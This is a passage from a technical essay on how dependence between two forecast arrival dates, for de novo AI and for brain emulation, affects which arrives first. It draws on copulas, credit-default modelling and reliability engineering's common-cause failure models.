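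The parallel with medicine is imperfect because a large trial measures each marginal distribution well, whereas a forecaster's two curves are opinions. Forecasters may eventually learn both arrival dates, though, while a trial cannot observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without the drug. Even so, a single pair of dates would provide little evidence about how they depend on each other. Greenland and colleagues regard independence as untenable in medicine because a patient has the same age, sex and genome with or without the drug. The two routes likewise share one world economy and one supply of computers, so independence should not be the default for them either.

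### When the range is narrow enough to act on

The usefulness of a range of 0 to 28% depends on the decision. An even bet that B will come first is a bad one, however the two dates depend on each other. If preparing for B to come first costs $1 million and saves $3 million if it does, preparation is worthwhile only if the chance is above 33%, so the two forecasts are enough to rule it out.

If preparation would save $10 million instead, the break-even chance is 10%, which lies inside the range. If the two routes are independent, the chance is 6.5%, which is too low to justify preparing. But if they are dependent, the same two forecasts could allow a chance above 10%, which would justify it.

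The range shrinks as the forecasts move apart. The next table keeps A as it was, and B's log-standard deviation at 0.7, but varies B's median:

| B's median wait | Chance that B is first if independent | Range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 42% | 0 to 87% |
| 20 years | 19% | 0 to 54% |
| 40 years | 6.5% | 0 to 28% |
| 80 years | 1.5% | 0 to 12% |
| 160 years | 0.2% | 0 to 5% |

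When the medians are close, the two forecasts barely constrain the order. When the medians are very far apart, the range is narrow in absolute terms, but in the last row its upper limit is about 19 times the answer under independence. That difference matters to someone preparing for an unlikely disaster. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) describes the same problem with treatment effects, where the limits are often too wide to be informative.

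All these ranges assume that both forecasts are right. If A's median stays at 8 years but its log-standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the answer under independence for the original B rises from 6.5% to 12%, and the upper limit rises from 28% to 38%. For forecasts decades ahead, errors in the forecasts themselves could easily matter as much as the unknown dependence. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's limits to cases where the marginal distributions may be somewhat wrong.

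### Facts that narrow the range

Asking for both forecasts again under a few named scenarios can narrow the range. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla do something similar for trials by calculating the limits separately for groups of similar patients.

Recall the made-up case in which de novo AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and otherwise arrives in 2055, while emulation has a 30% chance of arriving in 2045 and otherwise arrives in 2065. Emulation wins only if it is early and AI is late, so its chance of winning lies between 0 and 30%. Now suppose that the forecaster has two equally likely worlds in mind:

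| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives in 2035 | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that emulation arrives in 2045 | 50% | 10% |
| Highest possible chance that emulation is first | 10% | 10% |

The averages across the two worlds are still 60% and 30%. But AI is late only 10% of the time in the fast world, and emulation is early only 10% of the time in the slow world, so emulation cannot come first more than 10% of the time in either. The answers to four easy questions have cut the range from 30 percentage points to 10 and ruled out the 12% that came from assuming independence. The forecaster has still said nothing about the dependence within each world.

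Knowing that certain pairs of dates cannot occur also helps. The 2014 paper on treatment effects uses this kind of restriction. In the running example, suppose that anything able to delay A beyond 20 years would also delay B beyond 30. B can then arrive first only if it arrives within 20 years, which has a 16% chance, or if A takes more than 30 years, which has a 5% chance. The upper limit on B's chance of arriving first therefore falls from 28% to 21%.

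Knowing that the two dates tend to move together can do much more, provided that the forecaster states it precisely. Assume that the later B arrives, the higher the chance that A has not arrived by any given date. Then in futures where B arrives at exactly $t$, A is no more likely to be missing at $t$ than it is across all the futures in which B arrives at $t$ or later. That second chance is at most $\left[1-F_A(t)\right]/\left[1-F_B(t)\right]$, so

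$$P(T_B<T_A)\ \le\ \int_0^\infty f_B(t)\,\frac{1-F_A(t)}{1-F_B(t)}\,dt .$$

For the running example, this comes to about 8%, compared with 28% when the dependence could take any form. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla cite Frandsen and Lefgren (2021), who make a similar assumption about patients' outcomes. The assumption is reasonable if shared causes such as cheap computing account for most of the link between the routes. It could fail if the routes compete for the same researchers and money, since a long delay to B might then go with an early A.

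A forecaster may instead be willing to put a number on the strength of the dependence. *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets* (Fan and Soo Park, 2009) derives limits for when such a number is known. Knowing it generally still leaves a range, because joint distributions with the same marginals and the same overall strength of dependence can differ in how often an early B coincides with a late A.

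## Copulas: joining two forecasts with an assumed dependence

A forecaster who wants a single ordering probability, rather than a range such as 0 to 28%, has to assume how the two dates depend on each other. A copula is a function that specifies this dependence. It joins two marginal distributions into a joint distribution without changing either, so the forecaster can keep both date forecasts and vary only the dependence. The word comes from the Latin for a link or tie (Privault, 2026, *Correlation and Dependence*).

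### From dates to quantiles

A copula works with quantiles instead of dates. A date's quantile is the forecast probability of arrival by that date. In the running example, where route A has a median wait of 8 years and route B one of 40, a wait of 18 years is at quantile 0.845 for A and 0.127 for B. Quantile 0.25 corresponds to a wait of 4.7 years for A and 25 years for B.

If the forecast of a route's arrival date is continuous, the quantile of the actual date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the forecast's shape. Converting both routes' dates to quantiles therefore removes the information in the marginal distributions and leaves only the dependence between the dates.

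The copula $C(u,v)$ is the probability that A lands at or below quantile $u$ and B at or below quantile $v$. In 1959 Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has the form

$$P(T_A\le s,\ T_B\le t)=C\left(F_A(s),F_B(t)\right),$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the two cumulative curves. The converse also holds: any copula combined with any two marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, adds that only one copula fits a given joint distribution if both marginals are continuous. Several can fit if a forecast puts all the probability for a year on one date. A route that may never arrive causes no special difficulty. If it has a 20% chance of never arriving, every quantile above 0.8 stands for "never".

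Three simple copulas show the range of possible dependence. If the arrival dates are independent, $C(u,v)=uv$. If both routes always arrive at the same quantile of their forecasts, $C(u,v)=\min(u,v)$. If they always arrive at opposite quantiles, such as A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, $C(u,v)=\max(0,\,u+v-1)$.

### Measuring the dependence

Ordinary correlation is an awkward measure here because it changes if the forecaster uses the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the times themselves. Rank correlation uses only the order of the dates, so it depends on the copula alone. One version, Kendall's tau, compares two possible futures drawn at random. It is the probability that the future with the later A also has the later B, minus the probability that it has the earlier B. A tau of 1/3 means that the later A comes with the later B in two thirds of such pairs.

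Asking whether both routes will arrive by some deadline is a worse way to measure dependence, because the measured correlation changes with the deadline. In Li's example of two companies that might default on their debts, the correlation between their defaults is 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year, even though the copula is the same.

Even a good single measure of strength leaves out whether the routes tend to be extremely early together or extremely late together. This is tail dependence. For early arrivals, it is the limit of

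$$P(\text{B lands in its earliest } q \mid \text{A lands in its earliest } q)$$

as the fraction $q$ shrinks to zero. For late arrivals, the definition is the same with "latest" in place of "earliest". A war that stopped most research might make late dates cluster, while a sudden fall in the cost of computing might make early ones cluster.

Three widely used families of copula differ mainly in their tails:

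- The Gaussian copula is $\Phi_\rho\left(\Phi^{-1}(u),\Phi^{-1}(v)\right)$, where $\Phi_\rho$ is the joint cumulative distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. It has no tail dependence at either end unless $\rho=1$.
- The Clayton copula is $\left(u^{-\theta}+v^{-\theta}-1\right)^{-1/\theta}$ with $\theta>0$. Early arrivals cluster, with a tail dependence of $2^{-1/\theta}$, and late ones do not.
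- The Gumbel copula is $\exp\left(-\left[(-\ln u)^\theta+(-\ln v)^\theta\right]^{1/\theta}\right)$ with $\theta\ge1$. Late arrivals cluster, with a tail dependence of $2-2^{1/\theta}$, and early ones do not.

Kendall's tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ for the Gaussian, $\theta/(\theta+2)$ for the Clayton and $1-1/\theta$ for the Gumbel. Setting all three to a tau of 1/3 shows how much the same strength of dependence can hide:

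| Copula | If A is in its earliest 1%, chance that B is too | If A is in its latest 1%, chance that B is too |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1% |
| Gaussian, $\rho=0.5$ | 13% | 13% |
| Clayton, $\theta=1$ | 50% | 2% |
| Gumbel, $\theta=1.5$ | 7% | 42% |

The Gaussian copula still links fairly extreme dates, since 13% is well above 1%. The link weakens as the dates become more extreme and vanishes in the limit. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) show that the difference is visible in ordinary samples. They simulated 5,000 pairs of standard normal values with a Gaussian copula and 5,000 with a Gumbel copula, each set with a tau of about 0.5. Both values exceeded 2 in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

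### The running example with a Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula is the easiest to use when both forecasts are lognormal. The waiting times in the running example are

$$\ln T_A=\ln 8+0.8\,Z_A,\qquad \ln T_B=\ln 40+0.7\,Z_B,$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. B is first when $\ln T_B-\ln T_A$ is negative. This difference is normal with mean $\ln 40-\ln 8=\ln 5$ and variance $0.8^2+0.7^2-2(0.8)(0.7)\rho$, so

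$$P(T_B<T_A)=\Phi\left(\frac{-\ln 5}{\sqrt{0.64+0.49-1.12\,\rho}}\right).$$

The next table gives the result for several values of $\rho$, and repeats the calculation for a close race in which the medians are 12 years for A and 15 for B but the spreads are the same:

| $\rho$ | B first, medians 8 and 40 years | B first, medians 12 and 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10.8% | 43% |
| 0 | 6.5% | 42% |
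| 0.5 | 1.7% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 32% |

Positive dependence makes the gap between the two dates more predictable. B's median wait is still five times A's, but at $\rho=0.8$ the standard deviation of the difference in logarithms is 0.48, down from 1.06 under independence, so B is far less likely to come first.

How much the choice of $\rho$ matters depends on how the probability will be used. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.8 cuts B's chance of arriving first by a factor of about 150 in the lopsided race, but this is a drop of only 6.5 percentage points. In the close race, it cuts B's chance by less than a quarter, which is a drop of more than nine points. Someone insuring against an unlikely B-first future would care about the factor, while someone betting at roughly even odds would care about the percentage points.

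Varying $\rho$ covers only part of the range that the two forecasts allow. Even at $\rho=-1$, when the dates are perfectly opposed, B's chance of arriving first is only half of the 28% upper limit. The pairing of dates that attains 28% has negative dependence overall but positive dependence among the futures in which B wins, and no Gaussian copula can reproduce that pattern. A forecaster who tried every $\rho$ and reported the results as the full range would understate the uncertainty.

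A forecaster can also use the copula to revise one forecast when the other route arrives. Suppose $\rho=0.5$ and A arrives after exactly four years. That date is 0.87 standard deviations early on the logarithmic scale, so the forecaster should expect B to be about 0.43 standard deviations early, and B's median wait falls from 40 years to about 29.5. Deep, Zhou and Veeramani, in *Copula-based multi-event modeling and prediction using fleet service records*, use the same idea to predict breakdowns. They estimate a separate failure-time distribution for each kind of fault, join the distributions with a Gaussian copula, and revise the prediction for the remaining faults whenever one occurs. Their method predicted failures more accurately than the separate models.

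Deep and colleagues could estimate the correlations from the service records of many similar machines, including 40 industrial material-handling machines in one data set. A forecaster of AI has no such records, so must take $\rho$ from a causal model of the two routes or from expert judgement.

### Does positive dependence favour the earlier median?

In both columns of the table above, B has the later median, and its chance of being first falls as $\rho$ rises. With lognormal forecasts and a Gaussian copula this always happens, because raising $\rho$ shrinks the denominator in the formula and changes nothing else. It is tempting to conclude that positive dependence always favours the route with the earlier median. A small example shows that it does not. Let each route have five equally likely dates:

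| | A | B | First if both land on the same quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest fifth | 2030 | 2029 | B |
| Second fifth | 2035 | 2034 | B |
| Middle fifth | 2040 | 2041 | A |
| Fourth fifth | 2050 | 2049 | B |
| Latest fifth | 2060 | 2059 | B |

Route A's median arrival date is 2040, and route B's is 2041. If the dates are independent, all 25 pairs of dates are equally likely, and B arrives first in 14 of them, a probability of 56%. If both routes always land on the same quantile, the probability that B arrives first rises to 80%. If they always land on opposite quantiles, it falls to 40%. In this example, positive dependence makes B more likely to arrive first, even though its median is later.

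When both routes arrive at the same quantile of their respective forecasts, B's chance of being first is the share of quantiles at which B has the earlier date. The median is only one of those quantiles, and the length of the lead doesn't matter. B is more likely to arrive first because it leads at four of the five quantiles, even though it leads by only one year at each.

Positive dependence can also make the favourite under independence less likely to come first. If A's dates stay the same and B's are 2031, 2036, 2041, 2043 and 2045, B is earlier in 13 of the 25 pairs under independence, so it is the narrow favourite at 52%. But A is a year earlier in each of the first three fifths, so if both routes land on the same quantile, A is first with probability 60%. B's advantage under independence comes from pairs in which A is very late and B falls on any of its five dates, and dependence rules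 out most of those pairs.

At $\rho=1$, both routes arrive at the same quantile of their forecasts, so a route is certain to come first if its date is earlier at every quantile. This holds for two lognormal forecasts with different medians and equal spreads. If the spreads differ, the cumulative curves cross, and neither route is earlier at every quantile. In the close race, with medians of 12 and 15 years, the curves cross at about 72 years, so B still has a 1.3% chance of coming first, in the futures where both routes take longer than that.

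### Same strength, different form

The choice of copula changes the answer even when the strength of dependence stays the same. Applied to the running example, the three families give B these chances of being first:

| Copula | Kendall's tau = 0.33 | Kendall's tau = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.7% | 0.04% |
| Gumbel (late dates cluster) | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Clayton (early dates cluster) | 2.2% | 0.7% |

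At the moderate strength of dependence, the choice of copula hardly matters, given how uncertain the forecasts are. At the higher strength, the Clayton copula gives B about 15 times the chance that the Gaussian does.

The reason is that B can come first only if A is late. Under the Clayton copula, late dates for A and B are only weakly linked, so A can take more than 40 years while B arrives at about its median date. B's typical win then comes after about 40 years, as the right-hand column shows. Under the Gumbel copula, when A is very late, B usually is too, so most of B's wins come from futures in which B is unusually early, typically after about 12 years. The choice of copula therefore affects when to expect B to win as well as how often, which matters to anyone deciding when to prepare.

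Some families cannot express strong dependence at all. The Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula is

$$C(u,v)=uv\left[1+\theta(1-u)(1-v)\right],\qquad -1\le\theta\le1.$$

It is popular because it makes calculations easy. Suppose A has a constant hazard of 4 and B a constant hazard of 1, in any unit of time. Under independence B's chance of being first is its share of the total hazard, or 20%. With this copula it is

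$$\frac15+\theta\left(\frac15-\frac19-\frac13+\frac15\right).$$

Each fraction is B's chance of arriving first if the routes were independent and one, both or neither of their hazards were doubled. B's chance is 15.6% at full positive strength, $\theta=1$, and 24.4% at full negative strength.

Even at full strength, this copula has a Kendall's tau of only 2/9. If both routes always arrived at the same quantile of their respective forecasts, A's wait would always be a quarter of B's, and B would never be first. A forecaster who believed in strong dependence and set this copula to its maximum would therefore report a 15.6% chance of B arriving first when the right answer was close to zero.

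Reliability engineers make the same calculation for stress and strength. *On the dependency in stress-strength models* does this for two exponentially distributed quantities under several copulas, and plots the result against the dependence parameter. *On the Importance of Copula Choice in the Reliability* credits Domma and Giordano with an earlier version that used the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula.

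Anyone borrowing formulas from this literature should check which probabilities go into the copula. *Use of copula functions in error assessment due to deviation from dependence* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) distinguishes a copula applied to the probabilities that parts have failed from a "survival copula" applied to the probabilities that they still work. A Gumbel copula clusters late failures when applied to failure probabilities, but early failures when applied to survival probabilities. The choice makes no difference for the Gaussian and Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copulas, which treat early and late failures alike.

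Bhattacharjee and colleagues use survival copulas to measure the error from wrongly assuming independence in a machine that stops when its first part fails. If each of two parts has a 50% chance of still working at some date, independence gives a 25% chance that the machine still works. The Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula at its strongest positive dependence gives 31%. For two routes to AI, the chance that the machine still works corresponds to the chance that neither route has arrived by that date.

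### Credit markets

The largest practical use of this method has been in finance. Li worked on contracts whose value depended on when several companies would default on their debts. Market prices gave a distribution for each company's default time but not the joint distribution, and Li wrote that the problem of finding it "has no unique solution". The defaults were clearly not independent, since more companies default in a recession.

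Li took the solution from life insurance. According to *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), he had taught alongside Jacques Carriere, who was using copulas with two colleagues to price annuities for married couples. Insurers had treated the deaths of husband and wife as independent, although bereavement raises the risk of death. Allowing for the dependence cut the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li applied the same method to companies, treating a default like a death.

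One of Li's examples is a first-to-default contract that pays one dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. Each company has a constant hazard of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. If the defaults are independent, the total hazard is 50% a year and the contract is worth 58.23 cents. If they are perfectly correlated, all five companies default together, so the contract is worth the same as one on a single company, 16.48 cents. Li used a Gaussian copula to find the values in between. He drew correlated normal variables, converted them to quantiles and then to default times, and recorded the earliest time in each of 50,000 runs.

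The five companies are interchangeable, so correlation changes when the first default comes but leaves each company with a one-in-five chance of being first, unless the correlation is perfect. Two routes to AI with different forecasts are not interchangeable, so dependence affects both when the first one arrives and which one it is likely to be. Li also mentions contracts that pay depending on which company defaults first. An ordering probability is the value of such a contract if it pays one dollar when B is first, with no interest and no time limit.

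### What went wrong by 2008

Banks adopted the Gaussian version of Li's method for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds, and investors buy claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses. The highest loses money only if very many borrowers default together, so its value depends on how strongly defaults cluster.

In the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, written after the financial crisis, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for helping to bring down the banking system and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Donnelly and Embrechts identify three weaknesses. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it gives clusters of defaults too low a probability. It leaves out the economic causes of default, which makes it hard to test against an imagined recession. It also could not fit market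 prices with a single correlation. The correlation is a property of the loan pool, so every tranche should imply the same figure, but each implied a different one.

In a second article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) reply that the modellers knew the Gaussian copula's limits. Of the five interviewed modellers who gave an opinion of it before the crisis, four were negative. One modeller complained in February 2007 that copulas were "just a way of bolting together marginal distributions" and did not describe how events unfold over time. That complaint also applies to AI, because a copula does not describe how progress on one route changes the other.

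There had also been a public warning in May 2005. After a rating agency downgraded General Motors and Ford, prices moved so far that on some days no correlation could make the standard model match them. Banks kept using the model. Their accountants and risk controllers accepted it, and traders' bonuses depended on profits calculated with it. A trader using a better model would have appeared to lose money as long as everyone else priced with the old one.

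MacKenzie and Spears also argue that the losses large enough to threaten whole banks came instead from CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities. Banks often left the analysis to the rating agencies, which had little data on how such securities default together and relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. This modest correlation allowed banks to turn mediocre mortgage securities into CDOs with very large top-rated tranches. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these products and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

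Oldrich Vasicek's formula for a large pool of identical loans, which MacKenzie and Spears reproduce, shows how much a guess at the correlation can matter. If each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting and the correlation is 0.3, the chance that more than 30% of them default is 0.16%. If the correlation is really 0.6, that chance is 1.3%, about eight times as high, even though each loan's chance of defaulting is still 2%.

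On this account, the most damaging mistake was setting the correlation too low, and a copula with heavier tails would have only partly made up for it. Salmon's charge against the formula is too simple, but the defence that experts understood its flaws is not very reassuring, since they kept using it. A forecaster who picks $\rho$ for two routes to AI has even less data than the rating agencies had, and would do better to report results for several correlations and more than one copula than to rely on a single figure.

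## Common causes in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers face much the same problem as a forecaster with two separate date distributions. They often know how quickly each part of a machine fails, but not how often two parts fail together. Many reliability models start from a shared cause, such as heat in a shared room or the loss of a shared power supply, whereas a copula doesn't specify why two dates are related. To apply these models to AI, a forecaster replaces failure with arrival, so the first part to fail becomes the first route to arrive.

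### A shared environment

*Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system* (Lindley and Singpurwalla, 1986) proposes a simple model in which a harsh environment makes early failure more likely for every part. *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments* (Singpurwalla and Youngren, 1989) describes the general idea, which is to measure each part's failure rate on a test bench and multiply all the rates by one factor. The factor is above 1 if the real environment is harsher than the bench and below 1 if it is gentler. If the factor were known, the parts' lifetimes would be independent, so all the dependence comes from not knowing it. Medical statisticians call such a factor a frailty. David Clayton used the idea in 1978 to model chronic disease in families, whose members share a susceptibility that nobody can measure.

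For two routes to AI, the factor $Z$ could represent how favourable the world is to research in general. Suppose the yearly hazard is 8% times $Z$ for route A and 2% times $Z$ for route B. With time in units of 50 years, the hazards are $4Z$ and $Z$. Let $Z$ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes low values the most likely but leaves a 5% chance of a value above 3.

For any given $Z$, B's chance of arriving first is its share of the total hazard:

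$$P(T_B<T_A\mid Z)=\frac{Z}{4Z+Z}=\frac15 .$$

$Z$ cancels, so B's chance is exactly 20% in every environment and therefore 20% overall.

Now suppose that a forecaster has only the two marginal distributions. Averaging over $Z$ gives the chance that each route has not arrived by time $t$:

$$P(T_A>t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-z}e^{-4zt}\,dz=\frac{1}{1+4t},\qquad P(T_B>t)=\frac{1}{1+t}.$$

The median waits are 12.5 years for A and 50 years for B. If the forecaster treats the two dates as independent, B's chance of arriving first comes out as

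$$\int_0^\infty\frac{1}{(1+t)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+4t}\,dt=\frac49\ln4-\frac13\approx 28\%.$$

The extra eight percentage points come from cases in which B has a favourable environment and A has a poor one. These cases cannot happen in this model because both routes share the same environment. The error grows with the uncertainty about $Z$. If $Z$ has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2 instead of 1, the independence formula gives B a one-in-three chance, although the true chance is still 20%.

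The dependence here is moderate, with a Kendall's tau of 1/3. It is the same as that of a Clayton copula applied to the probabilities that the routes have not yet arrived, so late dates cluster. Ordinary correlation is undefined here. According to *On a generalization of a model by Lindley and Singpurwalla*, a 1990 letter, the correlation is one divided by the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, but it exists only if that parameter is above 2. An exponential distribution has a shape parameter of 1, and futures with $Z$ close to zero make even the average waiting time infinite.

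### When the shared factor does not cancel

$Z$ cancels only because it multiplies both hazards by the same amount. If it helps one route more than the other, the order depends on the environment. Suppose that $Z$ is equally likely to be 2 or 1/2, and that it can enter either hazard squared:

| Hazard of A | Hazard of B | B first if $Z=2$ | B first if $Z=1/2$ | B first overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
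| $4Z$ | $Z$ | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $4Z$ | $Z^2$ | 33% | 11% | 22% |
| $4Z^2$ | $Z$ | 11% | 33% | 22% |

In the second row, three quarters of the cases where B arrives first occur under good conditions, so they tend to be early. In the third row, three quarters occur under poor conditions, when both routes are slow. B has the same overall chance of arriving first in both rows, but somebody preparing for that outcome would need to be ready at very different times.

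B's overall chance is above 20% in both of these rows. If B is the slower route and its relative speed is as likely to double as to halve, doubling would raise its chance of arriving first by more than halving would lower it. This kind of uncertainty about relative speed therefore moves the slower route's chance towards 50%, whereas uncertainty about a change in speed that both routes share does not affect which arrives first.

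Bairamov (2011), in *Copula representations and order statistics for conditionally independent random variables*, gives a general method of calculating the ordering probability for each value of the shared factor, then averaging over the factor. In one example, a higher value of the factor tends to make one quantity smaller and the other larger. The probability that the first quantity is smaller ranges from 1/15 to 2/3 depending on the factor, but its average is 31/90, or 34%, compared with 33% if the quantities were independent. The average ordering probability can therefore be close to its value under independence even when the shared factor strongly affects which quantity is smaller.

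Even a factor that multiplies both hazards equally affects each route's chance of arriving first if the routes mature at different times. Suppose A's hazard is 8% a year and B's is 2%, both multiplied by $Z$, but B cannot arrive in the next ten years because it still has several stages to complete. B can arrive first only if A does not arrive in those ten years, so its chance is $e^{-0.8Z}\times20\%$. That is 9% if $Z=1$, 4% if $Z=2$ and 13% if $Z=1/2$. Better conditions for both routes reduce B's chance because they make A more likely to arrive before B can. Emulation may be in B's position, since it has several preliminary stages.

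### A common shock

Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, model two parts that can fail at the same moment. Three kinds of event occur independently, each at a constant rate. One destroys only the first part, another only the second, and the third, a common shock, destroys both.

For arrival times, let $\lambda_A$ be the rate of events that complete only route A, $\lambda_B$ the rate of those that complete only route B, and $\lambda_{AB}$ the rate of those that complete both. Whichever event happens first settles the order, so the probability of each result is that event's share of the total rate:

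$$P(T_B<T_A)=\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_{AB}},\qquad P(T_A=T_B)=\frac{\lambda_{AB}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_{AB}}.$$

If the total hazards stay at 4 per 50 years for A and 1 for B, and the common shock accounts for 0.5 of each, then events that complete only A have a rate of 3.5 and events that complete only B have a rate of 0.5. Adding the shock's 0.5 gives a total rate of 4.5, so A is first with probability 78%, B is first with probability 11%, and the routes tie with probability 11%.

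The next table varies the shock while keeping both marginal distributions fixed:

| Rate of the common shock | A first | Tie | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent routes) | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5% a year | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% a year | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| 1.5% a year | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 2% a year | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The common shock mainly produces ties in cases where B would otherwise have arrived first. Its rate cannot exceed B's total hazard of 2% a year. At that limit, B arrives only through the shock, so it can never be strictly first.

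A shock's effect on the order of failure is easy to miss in the joint distribution. Marshall and Olkin derive the most a shock can raise the chance that both parts survive to any two given ages, compared with parts that fail independently. For a shock of 1% a year, the maximum is only 3.9 percentage points, reached after about ten and a half years, yet the same shock nearly halves B's chance of being strictly first.

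A shock need not complete both routes every time. Marshall and Olkin obtain the same distribution if each common shock may destroy both parts, only one, or neither. A rate of 1% a year could therefore represent a major advance that comes once every 20 years on average and completes both routes one time in five. But the model assumes that a part that survives a shock is as good as new, whereas an advance that fell just short of completing a route would surely leave it closer to completion. Marshall and Olkin also raise both waiting times to the same power to get another standard lifetime distribution, which can at least make the hazards rise with time. This doesn't change the probabilities of a win or a tie, because it doesn't affect which waiting time is shorter or whether the two are equal.

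The date of the first arrival also helps predict the remaining wait for the second in the shared-environment model, but not in the common-shock model. With the exponential $Z$ above, an early arrival of A suggests that conditions are good for both routes. B's median further wait is 31 years if A arrives after five years, and 124 years if A arrives after 50. In the common-shock model, B's median further wait when A arrives first is 35 years in both cases. Marshall and Olkin prove more generally that the date of the first failure is independent of the gap between the two. A forecaster who would expect emulation sooner after hearing that de novo AI had arrived surprisingly early should not rely on a common shock alone.

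Singpurwalla and Youngren show how an environmental factor that affects both routes can produce common shocks. If the factor stays constant or varies smoothly, the routes never tie. If its effect builds up in sudden random jumps, each jump can complete both routes at once, and the arrival times follow Marshall and Olkin's distribution. If the hazards are again 4 for A and 1 for B, and the factor accumulated over any 50-year period has an exponential distribution with mean 1, their formulas give a 61% probability that A is first, 10% that B is first, and 29% that they tie. A factor that helps both routes in the same proportion has no effect on which arrives first if it acts smoothly, but it can change the order if it acts in bursts.

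### What a tie would mean

Two technologies are very unlikely to arrive at the same moment, so a tie has to mean arriving within a period too short to matter. If that period is one year and the routes are independent, with hazards of 8% and 2% a year, the chance of a tie is 3%. With the 1% shock, the chance rises to 13.5%, mostly because of the shock itself.

Marshall and Olkin's examples suggest several ways in which a tie could happen:

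- Two parts fail together when an essential input fails. Two routes could similarly be waiting for the same missing input, such as cheap enough computing.
- A jet engine explodes and destroys the one beside it. The first route to arrive could likewise complete the other soon afterwards, which is a direct effect of one route on the other and needs a different model.
- Two adjacent Geiger counters register the same particle. A single hybrid system might similarly meet the criteria for both routes, in which case the tie comes from how people classified it.

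In *Bivariate Exponentiated Generalized Linear Exponential Distribution with Applications in Reliability Analysis*, Ibrahim, Eliwa and El-Morshedy (2017) provide a more natural model for the missing input. Each item's date in their model is the later of two dates, one specific to that item and one common to both items. Suppose that each route needs one advance of its own and one that both share, and that any of the three advances is equally likely to come last. If the shared advance comes last, both routes arrive together. If A's own advance comes last, B arrives first, and if B's own advance comes last, A arrives first. Each result has a probability of one third. The formula that Ibrahim and colleagues print for the order gives one half here because it applies to independent dates and excludes ties.

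A forecast of which route will arrive first needs a rule for ties. With the 1% shock, B's chance of arriving first is 11% if ties count for A and 22% if they count for B, compared with 20% under independence. A tie could also matter in its own right, because much of the argument over which route would be safer to reach first assumes that the first to arrive will be the only one for a while. That argument would be much weaker if both arrived within months of each other.

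### The beta factor in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have the longest record of measuring this kind of dependence. A reactor has spare pumps, valves and generators so that it stays safe if one fails, but a spare doesn't help if the same fault stops both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes a common-cause event as one in which a shared cause directly leaves two or more parts in a failed state at about the same time.

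The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on this. It splits the probability $Q$ that a part fails into an independent share and a shared one:

$$Q=(1-\beta)\,Q+\beta\,Q .$$

Shared causes account for a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failure probability $Q$, so a shared cause stops every component in the group with probability $\beta Q$. Suppose that each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01%. If $\beta$ is 4%, a shared cause stops both with probability 0.04%, and the chance that both fail separately adds about 0.01%, so losing both pumps is about five times as likely as under independence. The shared cause resembles a Marshall–Olkin shock.

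With three or more parts, the beta-factor model ignores causes that stop some but not all. The NRC now uses a more detailed version called the alpha-factor model, though its handbook says the beta factor may still be useful where data are scarce. For a pair of parts tested in turn, the handbook's formulas estimate $\beta$ as the share of failure events that involve both parts. If the records contain 96 events that stopped one pump and four that stopped both, the estimate is 4%.

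The records are too sparse to use on their own. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory produce the estimates for American plants. They review failure reports to decide which failures had a shared cause, then combine the counts for each kind of part with a starting estimate pooled across many kinds. For pairs, this starting estimate was 4% with data from 1991 to 2005 and 2% with data from 1997 to 2015. It carries about as much weight as 23 recorded failures.

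The estimates therefore depend heavily on the amount of data. Only five of the plants had two or more turbine-driven pumps of one emergency type, and those pumps had no recorded failures to start between 2006 and 2020, so their estimate stays at the starting 2%. One group of motor-driven pumps had about 84 single failures to start and no shared ones, which lowered its estimate to 0.4%. An earlier version put that estimate at 0.6% because the analysts had mistakenly included another cooling system, along with two shared failures.

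Estimates also differ by cause and by equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that the starting estimates for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, are two to three times the general ones. Those for strainers, which filter water, are higher by a similar factor, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower. Shared failures fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that their rarity will make estimation increasingly difficult.

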